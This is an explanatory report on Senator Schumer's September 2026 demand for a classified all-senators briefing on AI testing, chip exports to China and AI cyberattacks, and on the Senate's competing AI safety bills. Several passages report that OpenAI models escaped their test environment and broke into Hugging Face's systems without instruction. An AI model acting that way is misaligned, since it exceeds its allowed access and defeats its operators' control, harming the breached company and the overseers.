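# Schumer's September 2026 demand for a classified AI briefing for all senators

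## Background: classified Senate briefings and the alarm over AI in September 2026

On September 14, 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded that the Trump administration give all 100 senators a classified briefing on advanced artificial intelligence. He wanted to hear how the government tests the most capable AI models, keeps key technology from China and is preparing for cyberattacks that use AI. Schumer set no date and named no officials, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026), and by early December there was no public report that the briefing had taken place. The administration's process for testing models before release was still secret three weeks after the demand, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

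Schumer had made several such demands before, mostly about military action, and as a senator in the minority he had little power to enforce them. The administration's responses to those demands are a fair guide to what he could expect this time.

### How an all-senators briefing comes about

An all-senators briefing is a closed session in which officials or outside experts present information and take questions. Any senator can attend, and the session may be classified or unclassified. In a committee hearing, by contrast, a smaller group of senators questions witnesses, often in public and under oath.

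A request for a classified briefing can take almost any form. Schumer has made his by letter to cabinet secretaries, in a post on X, in a speech on the Senate floor and in a remark to reporters as he left another briefing. Much of what follows a request is custom. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) traces the arrangements for sharing secrets with lawmakers partly to written rules and partly to practice, including informal agreements between legislators and executive officials.

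In those agreements the executive branch has more leverage because it has the information. The agency that produced a document classifies it as Confidential if disclosure would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The administration also chooses who will speak. Before one briefing on Iran, Roll Call (2025) reported that the administration had "offered" senators the secretaries of defense and state. A majority leader whose party holds the White House can arrange more of the briefings himself. Schumer was in that position in June 2023, when Reuters reported that he had scheduled three briefings on AI for senators, one of them classified.

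The Office of Senate Security has set the standards for handling classified information in the Senate since 1987, and senators obtain secure spaces through it. Senators and their aides may never discuss anything above Secret in a personal office, and they should not discuss information classified Secret or lower there if a secure location is available. Classified sessions are therefore usually held in a secure room in the Capitol, officially called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Few aides can attend, because a senator may normally have only two personal staff members with security clearances, or three if the senator sits on certain committees. The senator's technology adviser may well not be one of them.

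The rules on what senators may say after a classified briefing are not entirely settled. Unlike members of the House of Representatives, senators do not swear an oath not to disclose classified information, although their cleared staff must sign nondisclosure agreements. Senators are still not free to repeat what they hear. The Senate's Ethics Committee investigates allegations of improper conduct and violations of law, and it is specifically required to investigate unauthorized disclosures of intelligence from the Senate Intelligence Committee.

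After classified briefings, senators give waiting reporters their verdict and sometimes repeat part of the content. After a December 2025 briefing on military strikes against boats, two Republicans told reporters that the boats had mainly carried cocaine, and a Democrat relayed the reason he had heard for withholding a video. Senators evidently feel able to repeat some of what they hear, but how much they can repeat from a given briefing depends on how the agencies have classified the material. Outsiders cannot check a senator's claim that he learned nothing.

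### What a minority leader can and cannot do

Schumer was minority leader in September 2026, the head of the smaller party in the Senate. The majority leader, Republican John Thune of South Dakota, controlled the Senate's schedule, and his party chaired its committees. So when Democrats wanted public hearings on the war with Iran in March 2026, they had to ask Thune for them by letter (Office of Sen. Tim Kaine, 2026).

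A minority leader has some privileges involving classified information, but they do not help much with AI. By law he belongs to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders of both chambers and the heads of the two intelligence committees, whom the executive branch may notify of certain covert operations instead of the full intelligence committees. He can also waive the limit on how many cleared staff a senator may have. The Gang of Eight law does not cover the testing of commercial AI models or the licensing of chip exports, because these are not covert operations. Even on military matters, the notice he receives can lack basic details. Schumer complained in June 2025 that officials had called him before the American strikes on Iran without naming the country.

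Senate committees hold the power to compel an official to appear. Senate Rule XXVI authorizes them to subpoena witnesses and documents, and each committee decides who may use that authority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026), the chair most commonly acts with the agreement of the ranking member, the committee's senior minority-party senator. Many committees can also authorize a subpoena by majority vote.

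Subpoena rules vary by committee in ways that would have mattered for Schumer's three subjects. On the Commerce Committee, the chair needs the ranking member's approval but may proceed if no objection arrives within 72 hours, not counting weekends. The committee can overrule an objection by a vote. On the Banking Committee, which handles export controls (the rules that require a license to send specified technology abroad), the chair needs the agreement of either the ranking member or a committee majority. Armed Services requires a majority. The chair of Homeland Security can proceed after notifying the minority in writing. Democrats on several committees could therefore slow down a Republican chair's subpoena, but they could not issue one on any of these committees without Republican votes. A subpoena would also bring the official before only one committee, while Schumer had asked for a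 session with the whole Senate.

Congress can also apply pressure through its control of spending. During the dispute over the boat strikes, lawmakers put a clause in the annual defense bill that would cut Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget by a quarter unless he released a video. This approach also requires a majority, and it is slow.

Any senator can organize an AI briefing without the administration. Five days before Schumer's demand, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported that Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, would hold a bipartisan briefing the following week on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. But a senator acting alone cannot make federal officials come and describe an unpublished testing process.

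Schumer's demand was a public appeal to people who were free to ignore it. The balance of power changed in November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. Schumer now faces a challenge for majority leader from Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026). Van Hollen is campaigning on AI legislation and stronger committee oversight of the industry. Whoever wins will control the schedule and have friendly committee chairs, but the administration will still decide which officials it offers for a briefing.

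### Three earlier requests

The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites over a weekend in June 2025. That Monday, Schumer publicly asked for an immediate classified briefing for himself, but he had not received one by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Schumer fumes over postponed Iran briefing from White House*. A briefing for all senators was scheduled for that Tuesday afternoon. According to the Cowley Post's *Schumer angered over postponement of Senates Iran-Israel conflict briefing*, the original briefers were State Department officials, Joint Chiefs chairman Dan Caine, CIA director John Ratcliffe and director of national intelligence Tulsi Gabbard. The administration then moved the session to Thursday so that Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who were in Europe, could attend.

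This brought more senior people into the room, but Schumer thought it would make the briefing worse. The Associated Press reported that he expected talking points from Hegseth and said he would rather hear from Caine and the State Department's specialists. Many senators also wanted the briefing before they decided how to vote on a war powers resolution. The resolution, due on the floor that week, would restrict the president's use of force without authorization from Congress.

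The Thursday session did take place, and Caine attended after all, along with Ratcliffe, Rubio and Hegseth. The Daily Herald reported that senators came out divided by party. Several Republicans said the briefing supported Ratcliffe's public statement that the strikes had severely damaged Iran's nuclear program. Schumer said it had raised more questions than it answered.

The second case took much longer. In September 2025 American forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific, that the administration said were carrying drugs. Twenty-five senators wrote to the Pentagon on September 10 to ask for the legal authority and the evidence, and at the end of October Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said no answers had come. On October 29 defense officials set out the legal justification in a classified briefing, but only to selected Republican senators. Roll Call's *Warner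 demands intel sharing after secret GOP Venezuela briefing* reports that Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said every senator ought to have the information. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who attended, said he had learned only on arrival that Democrats were excluded and that he would not have done it that way. A White House spokeswoman answered that the Pentagon had held nine bipartisan briefings on the strikes.

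Two days later Schumer and six other senior Democrats asked Rubio, Hegseth and Gabbard to brief the full Senate immediately. In their letter, which is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Murray, Schumer, Top Democrats on National Security Committees Urge Trump Administration* (2025), they called the one-party session a breach of longstanding practice. They contrasted it with the first Trump administration, when cabinet-level officials regularly briefed all members of Congress during the campaign against the Islamic State in Syria.

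The administration then held a smaller meeting on November 5, when Rubio and Hegseth briefed a dozen congressional leaders and senior committee members of both parties. It was the first time the two had done so since the strikes began (Grisales, 2025, *Rubio, Hegseth brief lawmakers on boat strikes as frustration grows on Capitol Hill*). Schumer, who attended, said as he left that he had not heard enough and was now asking for a briefing for all senators, according to Newsday. Later that month he asked again, this time for Rubio to explain the military buildup around Venezuela (Washington Examiner, *Schumer demands Rubio give Senate briefing on US military buildup around Venezuela*).

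The full Senate got its briefing on December 16, 46 days after the letter. In that time the reported death toll from the strikes had risen from 61 to more than 90. Schumer said the officials had come "empty handed", because Hegseth would not show all senators the unedited video of a September strike that killed two survivors of an earlier one. Hegseth said the armed services committees would see it the next day. States Newsroom's *Lawmaker views on Caribbean strikes unchanged after Hegseth briefing* (2025) found senators as divided after the briefing as before it.

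The third case came out of the 2026 war with Iran. President Trump announced an agreement with Iran on Sunday, June 14, and both Republicans and Democrats said they needed to know more about it, according to Jalonick, Mascaro and Cappelletti (2026), in *Trump's Iran deal greeted with skepticism and scrutiny on Capitol Hill*. Two days later, Schumer demanded a briefing and the release of the terms in a floor speech. Some of the president's allies still wanted more information, according to Roll Call's *Senators want a briefing as Trump touts Iran ‘deal’* (2026).

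The briefing came roughly two weeks after the announcement. Schumer called it "delayed, deficient, and devoid of details" in a statement that day, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Statement After Trump Admin Delivers Delayed And Deficient Briefing*. He said Rubio had confirmed to him that Iran would collect billions in oil revenue and keep its leverage over the Strait of Hormuz. The Jerusalem Post attributed the confirmation to Rubio and Steve Witkoff, the president's envoy. Schumer wanted Rubio to make the same defense publicly and under oath before the Foreign Relations Committee.

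Schumer's low opinion of all three briefings should be partly discounted, because an opposition leader has reason to complain whatever he hears, and Republicans at the June 2025 briefing came out satisfied. It is harder to dispute that the briefings were delayed, or that the administration eventually briefed the whole Senate each time. One likely reason it did so is that senators had war powers resolutions to consider. There were such resolutions in June 2025 and again in June 2026. In December 2025, Adragna (2025) reported, Ruben Gallego of Arizona was offering one to end the boat strikes just as the administration agreed to come. An administration that wants to keep its party united before such a vote has a motive to send its secretaries to the Capitol. Schumer's request for an AI briefing was not tied to a vote of that kind.

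### From the Hugging Face breach to the September warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped the closed environment in which it was testing them, connected to the internet and got into the systems and databases of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share code. Nobody had instructed the models to do this. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, reported a similar scare. Safety researchers use the term "loss of control" for cases in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Senators now had a concrete incident to cite when they raised that worry.

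Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3. Their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), called the breach "a dramatic example" of the risks, but most of it concerned the government's improvised way of restricting access to powerful models. In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide within hours and restored access gradually after negotiations. The senators asked what legal authority the administration was relying on and what standards it used to decide such cases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Schumer continued this effort six weeks later, but asked for a classified briefing for all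 senators.

The alarm rose sharply in the second week of September. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build systems that improve themselves. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that AI companies, including his own, should improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said within hours that they agreed, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Their agreement didn't commit them to anything, but politicians could now argue that the companies themselves thought the pace was too fast.

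Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, used that argument on television the next morning, September 13. He said that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" and should help slow down AI development, as the chief executives had acknowledged was necessary. He also said that House Democrats would meet that Tuesday with AI as a high priority, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). The same day, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race to China. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, a fellow Republican, had called for a special session to do so. Trump largely rejected the alarm.

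Congress returned from recess on Monday, September 14, the day Schumer made his demand. The House had four legislative days left before its members went home to campaign for the November 3 elections. Several AI bills were circulating in the House, including one that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, but none was close to becoming law. In the Senate, a bipartisan group was working on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them, but it had published no text. A briefing was one of the few things a minority leader could request with any hope of getting it before the election, because it required no bill text or majority vote.

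## What Schumer asked for and the case he made

Schumer made his demand in a press statement on the morning of Monday, September 14. He said that "warning bells are ringing louder than they ever have" and that the Trump administration "is looking the other way." According to eNCA, he also said, "If Trump does not act, Congress must."

*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, from a local news site in upstate New York, is the fullest account of the statement. Schumer wanted senior officials to answer three questions, at least two of which he had been working on for months.

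### The three questions

Schumer's first question was about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. He asked how the administration tests these models before companies deploy them, how it judges potentially severe risks, and what safeguards are in place. He pointed out that the administration had not published its testing framework, the voluntary review process set up under an executive order in June. So a senator could know that the government was reviewing models without knowing what it was looking for or what happened when a model did badly. "Severe risks" is a broad phrase that could cover both a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and one that escapes its operators' control.

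Second, he asked what the administration was doing to keep advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them and other critical American technology from reaching China and helping its technological and military development. A Chinese company that buys chips can start training models with them immediately, while one that buys the equipment may eventually make its own chips.

When Trump earlier allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 chip to China, Schumer told the Senate that the president was "selling out America for his own ego and his own gain", according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks on Donald Trump's Reckless Decision*. By asking the same administration how it was keeping chips out of China, Schumer was partly repeating that accusation. The timing helped his case, because Trump was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the following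 week.

The third question was how the government would defend hospitals, water systems, energy grids, schools, election systems and telecommunications networks against attacks that use AI. Schumer named these as possible targets but did not report a new attack on any of them. Local governments and private companies run most of them, so a federal plan to protect them would largely involve coordinating with those operators. Election systems were a pressing case because the midterms were seven weeks away.

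Schumer had asked for a plan of this kind in May, in a letter to the Department of Homeland Security. CyberScoop reported that he wanted it by July 1 and doubted the department could do the job. It had cut funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passes warnings about cyberattacks to state and local governments. The department's cybersecurity agency had also gone without a Senate-confirmed director for all of Trump's second term. Schumer wrote that "there could not be a worse time" to undercut the center's work, according to MeriTalk's *Schumer Presses DHS for Frontier AI Cyber Response Plan for SLTT Governments*. Route Fifty's *‘No time to waste’ in prepping governments for AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that administration officials had promised to share more information, especially after they released a national cyber strategy in March. Schumer raised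 the subject again in September, which suggests that he had not received an answer that satisfied him.

Some Republicans shared Schumer's worry. Ten days after his statement, Todd Young of Indiana warned that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Young had been one of the two Republicans in the bipartisan AI group that Schumer joined as majority leader.

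### What the statement left out

Schumer did not say which officials should come or when, and the reports of his statement mention no deadline for a reply. He announced no bill or new export restriction. His May letter was much more specific, asking one department to produce one plan by a set date. His October 2025 letter about the boat strikes named the three officials he wanted to hear from.

The missing names matter because no single department could answer all three questions. The Commerce Department licenses chip exports, for example, while Homeland Security works with states and cities on cyberattacks. Because Schumer addressed his demand to the administration as a whole, no department had a particular duty to reply. The administration could also choose the speakers. It had done so before the June 2025 briefing on Iran, and that had annoyed Schumer.

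Schumer may have left out who would attend because a press statement is not the place to settle such details, and his staff could have pursued them privately. He does not appear to have followed the statement with a formal letter, but his office could have sent one without publishing it.

Five other Democrats had put their questions about testing in a letter in August. In early October, Gold reported, two Democratic senators sent the administration a letter about the industry's influence on the unpublished framework. Both letters were narrower than Schumer's demand, which made them harder to answer with generalities.

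### The case for a briefing

Schumer's main evidence was that industry leaders were warning about the pace and risks of AI development. Their warnings carry some weight because these executives have a financial interest in building more capable models quickly and know more than almost any senator about what the next models will be able to do.

The government had a process for checking such models but would not publish it. Schumer argued that federal officials owed senators answers about safety and security, and that Congress might have to act if the administration did not. His reported remarks do not explain how the two points connect, but a senator deciding whether to make testing compulsory needs to know what the voluntary tests cover, how many companies take part and what officials do with a bad result. Without that information, the Senate could pass a law that duplicates a working process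 or leave a failing one in place.

Inviting all 100 senators also made sense. AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, and eNCA observed that responsibility for it is split among committees that rarely act together. A briefing for the Intelligence Committee alone would have left out most of the senators who would write a law on testing or chips. A single session would at least have given all senators the same information to start from.

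The case was weaker on documented incidents. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* noted that the release contained no independent findings that a particular model had caused harm or defied instructions in such an incident. Schumer could have cited the well-documented Hugging Face breach, as the five Democrats who wrote in August had done. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach the week before Schumer spoke, according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

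A senator does not need proof of harm to ask for information, so the omission does not invalidate Schumer's demand. But it left him asking people to accept the danger on the word of AI executives, who have a commercial reason to describe their products as immensely powerful. The Hugging Face breach would have been better evidence and would have given officials a specific incident to explain.

His claim that the administration was "looking the other way" is hard to reconcile with its actions over the summer. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two models. Around the same time, OpenAI limited public access to its GPT-5.6 model after discussions with officials, the Washington Examiner reported. In early August the government introduced its voluntary security review, although industry observers doubted it had much force.

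The complaint in the August letter fits these facts better. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, described the government's reactions to new models as haphazard and its standards for judging them as opaque. On that view, the administration was intervening, sometimes drastically, without explaining its rules. Schumer's first question addressed this problem, but the slogan at the top of his statement did not.

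Senators were already working on legislation without waiting for a briefing. Semafor had reported growing consensus behind the scenes for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. On the morning of Schumer's demand, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that talks in the Senate Commerce Committee could advance that week. Majority leader John Thune had spoken to Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on the Saturday night about a "path forward" on legislation they were working on. They evidently thought they knew enough to begin, but a briefing could still have improved the bipartisan bill, since it dealt with testing and the administration was already running its own tests.

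The weakest part of Schumer's statement was the threat that Congress would act, because he had no majority and offered no bill. Some House Democrats went further that same day, asking Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Schumer's own record also weakened the threat. In 2024, when he was majority leader, his bipartisan working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, but the Associated Press found that there had been little follow-up.

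### Foreign adversaries or runaway models

Schumer's questions largely did not address the warnings he cited. Jacob Coxon, the departing researcher, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were worried mainly about what American companies were building and how fast. None of Schumer's three questions was about the pace of development. Export controls limit what China can buy or make, and would not stop an American model from escaping an American company's test environment.

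Only the first question could have led directly to a discussion of loss of control, and only if the government's tests cover it. The question about cyberattacks partly overlaps with the problem. As the Hugging Face breach showed, AI models can carry out an attack that nobody ordered, and a hospital needs much the same defenses whether or not a person is directing the attack. But as reported, Schumer asked about protecting infrastructure, not about how to keep control of the models themselves.

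Bernie Sanders was offering senators a briefing that dealt much more directly with the warnings about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, were to speak at his September 16 session, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Senators who went to both briefings would still have learned something more from Schumer's, such as what intelligence agencies know about Chinese chip purchases.

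Schumer has not publicly explained why he concentrated on China and cyberattacks, but he may have had tactical reasons. Officials hold classified information on both subjects, and Republicans who would resist new rules for American companies can still worry about China or a cyberattack that cuts off power.

Readers who saw only the headlines could easily have missed the distinction. FingerLakes1.com's headline referred to a briefing on "AI risks and China", which omits cyberattacks and could suggest a session on whether AI might run out of control. AFP's report, carried by eNCA under the headline "Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act", went straight from Schumer's demand to Coxon's accusations against the AI companies. Both articles described the three subjects accurately in the text. The misleading impression came from what appeared alongside the demand, and Schumer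 had encouraged it by opening with the warnings about AI.

News outlets also shortened the China question in different ways. The Stochastic Parrot's *Schumer Asks for a Classified Briefing on AI* (2026), an automated comparison, written by language models, of coverage from 15 outlets, found no factual contradictions among them. But AFP mentioned only advanced chips, The Hill added manufacturing equipment, and AP referred more generally to American technology. People who read only AFP's version would not have known that Schumer also asked about the machines China needs to make its own chips.

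According to the same comparison, the Washington Examiner, citing Punchbowl News, wrote that Schumer "plans to call for" the briefing, while USA TODAY wrote that he "demanded" it. Schumer's office had probably told Punchbowl, a newsletter with many readers in Congress, about the request in advance. That would be normal for a statement written partly to win coverage on the day Congress returned.

### What Schumer did next

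Schumer spent much of the following weeks on his second question. Within days he urged Trump on the Senate floor to restrict China's access to advanced chips before the meeting with Xi, according to *Schumer urges Trump to block advanced AI chip sales to China* (2026). Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that he held a news conference about the meeting on September 23 with Democrats Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Andy Kim of New Jersey.

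By November, Schumer's case on chips was far more detailed than his September statement, and it didn't depend on officials agreeing to a briefing. He told the Senate that the administration had approved the export of roughly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies in the six months after it loosened the rules. He also asked Congress to pass three bills to tighten control of such exports, according to *Demokrat Senatör Schumer, Trump'ı Çin'e yapay zeka çipleri satarak ulusal güvenliği tehlikeye*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

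If Schumer repeated his demand for a briefing during these weeks, it attracted little attention. Other Democrats had moved on to asking for legislation and new institutions. On November 19 John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for majority leader, to say that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI. In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he called for independent evaluation of AI systems and suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on systems that improve themselves. He did not mention the classified briefing.

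## How Senate leaders responded

Majority leader John Thune is not known to have replied publicly to Schumer's request. He talked to reporters about AI on September 14, the day of the request, and again on September 15 after the Senate's weekly party lunches. On September 23 he gave Axios an interview on the subject. The published accounts include his views on the dangers of AI, on legislation and on President Trump, but no reply to Schumer. He may have replied privately or in remarks that received no coverage.

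Schumer addressed his demand to the administration, so Thune did not owe him a reply. Thune could still have helped by joining the demand, because officials would have found a request from both Senate leaders harder to ignore.

In his general comments on AI, Thune neither accepted nor rejected Schumer's demand. A senator's position on new rules for AI companies does not determine whether they would support a classified briefing. There is also no sign that Republican senators agreed on a response. Several said their September 15 policy lunch did not cover AI regulation in depth, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

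### Thune's "light touch"

On September 14, Thune's first day back after a five-week break, a reporter asked him whether AI posed an existential threat to humanity. He replied that there were "some potential consequential risks", according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). He said guardrails on frontier models "make sense" to him, but he wanted a "light touch". He complained that some people always talk about the worst case, and said that the United States was in a race with China and that AI had "huge upside".

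Nine days later, Thune was a little firmer. "I do think that the threats are real," he said in an interview, although he also accused some people of "fear mongering" (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). He and Schumer therefore agreed that frontier models could be dangerous but disagreed about how much the government should require of the companies.

Thune was also better informed than most of his colleagues. He had chaired the Commerce Committee, which handles much of AI policy, and had worked on AI bills for years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called him to discuss AI safety before publishing his September essay, and they also talked about Thune's bill. Trump was publicly calling the fears a "hoax", but Thune had spoken with him privately and believed he was "not really dug in" against guardrails. Thune had a reason to describe Trump as persuadable, because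 he was sponsoring a bill that would need the president's signature.

Thune has not said why he did not take up Schumer's request. It may be partly because he can talk directly to the president and to the head of a leading AI company, so he has less to gain from a briefing than senators who can do neither.

### The bill with Klobuchar and Cruz

Thune preferred to talk about the bill he was writing with Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. It builds on a similar bill that Thune and Klobuchar got out of committee in the previous Congress. The new bill would require developers of frontier models to guard against catastrophic risks, report serious ones to the government and draw up plans to deal with them, but testing before release would be optional.

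Thune told Kight that Democrats had two main objections. They wanted to make testing mandatory, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted to let the Commerce Department write AI rules. Thune worried that this would give the executive branch too much power. Klobuchar was trying to win over Cantwell and Chris Coons of Delaware before the sponsors reintroduced the bill.

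Thune's worry is reasonable, since a department that can write its own rules can also expand them. But the Commerce Department was already using considerable power without such rules. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and in August senators were still asking what standards it had applied. A department normally has to publish a draft of formal rules and take comments, so Cantwell's proposal might have made Commerce's decisions more predictable.

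The briefing Schumer demanded could have helped with the other objection, because the administration's testing framework, like the testing in Thune's bill, was voluntary. Without evidence of how the framework was working, Thune could assume companies would cooperate, while Democrats could assume they would not.

Cantwell went beyond asking for changes to the bill and opposed a light-touch approach altogether. On the Senate floor, she called for strong federal standards with "independent testing and real safeguards for the American people". She also opposed letting federal law override state laws on the same subject (preemption) if the federal standard was too weak.

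On September 10, sources had told Semafor that this bill was the only one with a chance before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Five days later, Thune himself sounded doubtful, calling it the "right approach" but adding, "we'll see if, with everything going on right now … it gets any traction."

John Barrasso of Wyoming, the Republican majority whip, was more pessimistic. He saw no proposal far enough along to reach a vote, Roll Call reported, and he mentioned the short time before the recess and the Senate's other priorities. He did not rule out a law later. Cruz said his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup, a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it, but he was unsure whether the parties would agree.

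They did not agree in time. As the Senate began its last week before the midterms, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs. Thune had said earlier that the Senate might vote on a version of a House bill on those costs. Data centers had dominated the AI debate in Washington until the September warnings, and Republicans and the White House were eager to show that voters would not pay for the centers' power.

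### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

On September 29, the parties argued over an AI safety bill that did not yet have a number. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which passes a measure without a vote unless a senator objects. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the bill's main terms.

Warner wanted to create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers. Companies would have to put a safety plan in place and give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. The reporting rules would presumably have covered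 a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

Warner described the bill as "pared down as possible" and said he had not met a senator of either party who thought the Senate should do nothing. He argued that without safety rules, Congress might also fail on related problems such as jobs and legal liability. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, argued that standards should be mandatory because AI companies were heading for some of the largest stock market listings in history. He doubted that they would restrain themselves voluntarily when they could maximize the value of those listings. Andy Kim of New Jersey cited the safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks, but acknowledged that some companies had taken steps in response.

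Cruz objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He said he shared the concerns about AI safety but thought Warner would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. Cruz preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and he described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China.

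Cruz's last reason was procedural. He said that Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner" and that a strong bill needed both parties. He was apparently complaining about a bill that Democrats had written by themselves, and he was not commenting on Schumer's closed briefing.

The procedural complaint had some merit. Passing the bill by unanimous consent would have created a new regulator without a recorded vote. It would also have bypassed Cruz's committee, which handles most AI legislation and would usually have a chance to amend such a bill. Warner must have expected an objection, but the request at least made a Republican explain in public why the bill should not pass, just as the Senate was about to leave for the campaign.

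Cruz's accusation of haste was less convincing because he, Thune and Klobuchar had still not reintroduced their own bill, even though an earlier version had been through committee. By the end of September, Democrats who rejected Cruz's alternative as too weak could judge it only from descriptions by Thune and others.

The two bills, as reported, were closer than the exchange on the floor suggested. Both would make companies report serious dangers to the government and plan for them. They differed on whether the government should see every frontier model before its release, and on who should write the technical standards. The 45-day rule would also have made companies wait more than six weeks to sell a finished model, in a market where rivals release new ones every few months.

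State laws were another obstacle, and choosing between the two bills would not remove it. Republicans wanted a federal law to replace state rules on AI, while Cantwell would accept that only in exchange for a strong federal standard. A House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a version of that trade. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, and states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years. Roll Call reported that some safety advocates and Democrats disliked the bill for that reason.

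Schatz did not expect the Senate to return to the subject before the election unless there was a "catastrophic event" involving AI, in which case he thought senators should come back to Washington. Otherwise, he wanted them to take it up in the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

### Republicans who wanted more

Josh Hawley of Missouri agreed with the Democrats on mandatory testing. In a Washington Post op-ed on the day of Warner's request, he argued that, for national security reasons, frontier models should have to be tested before release. He also planned a bill on AI companies' legal liability.

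Hawley already had a testing bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would require the Energy Department to set up a program to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. The department runs the national nuclear laboratories, so it has experience with dangerous technology and secrecy. Warner and Cantwell wanted to give the Commerce Department the main role.

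Hawley's explanation of the bill comes close to Schumer's first question. He believed the administration was doing some testing "informally" and was glad of it, but he told reporters he wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that Congress would know it would continue. He thus accepted that the administration was acting, whereas Schumer accused it of "looking the other way".

Other Republicans took positions between Hawley's and Cruz's. Gold reported that Todd Young of Indiana pressed the White House for more oversight. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected Trump's description of the fears as a hoax but wanted industry to lead. He suggested that companies start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate themselves and what penalties violators should face. Congress could then put some of the results into law. On September 29 he also suggested certification,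 perhaps modeled on the international standards for quality management.

Neither Hawley nor Tillis is reported to have backed the briefing. Schumer might have won some Republican support by asking a few Republicans to join his request. A Republican who wanted to know more about the government's testing could more easily have signed a bipartisan letter than endorsed a statement accusing Trump of neglect.

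Some Democrats wanted the Senate to have a lasting source of information on AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee dedicated to coordinating AI policy on the same day as the dispute over Warner's bill, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Ruben Gallego of Arizona urged Senate leaders in a letter to create such a committee. His office said the committee should hold hearings in response to national security concerns and examine AI's effects on workers, children, elections and critical infrastructure. Such a committee could question officials repeatedly, while an all-senators briefing might last only an hour or two.

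### The election and Hickenlooper's letter

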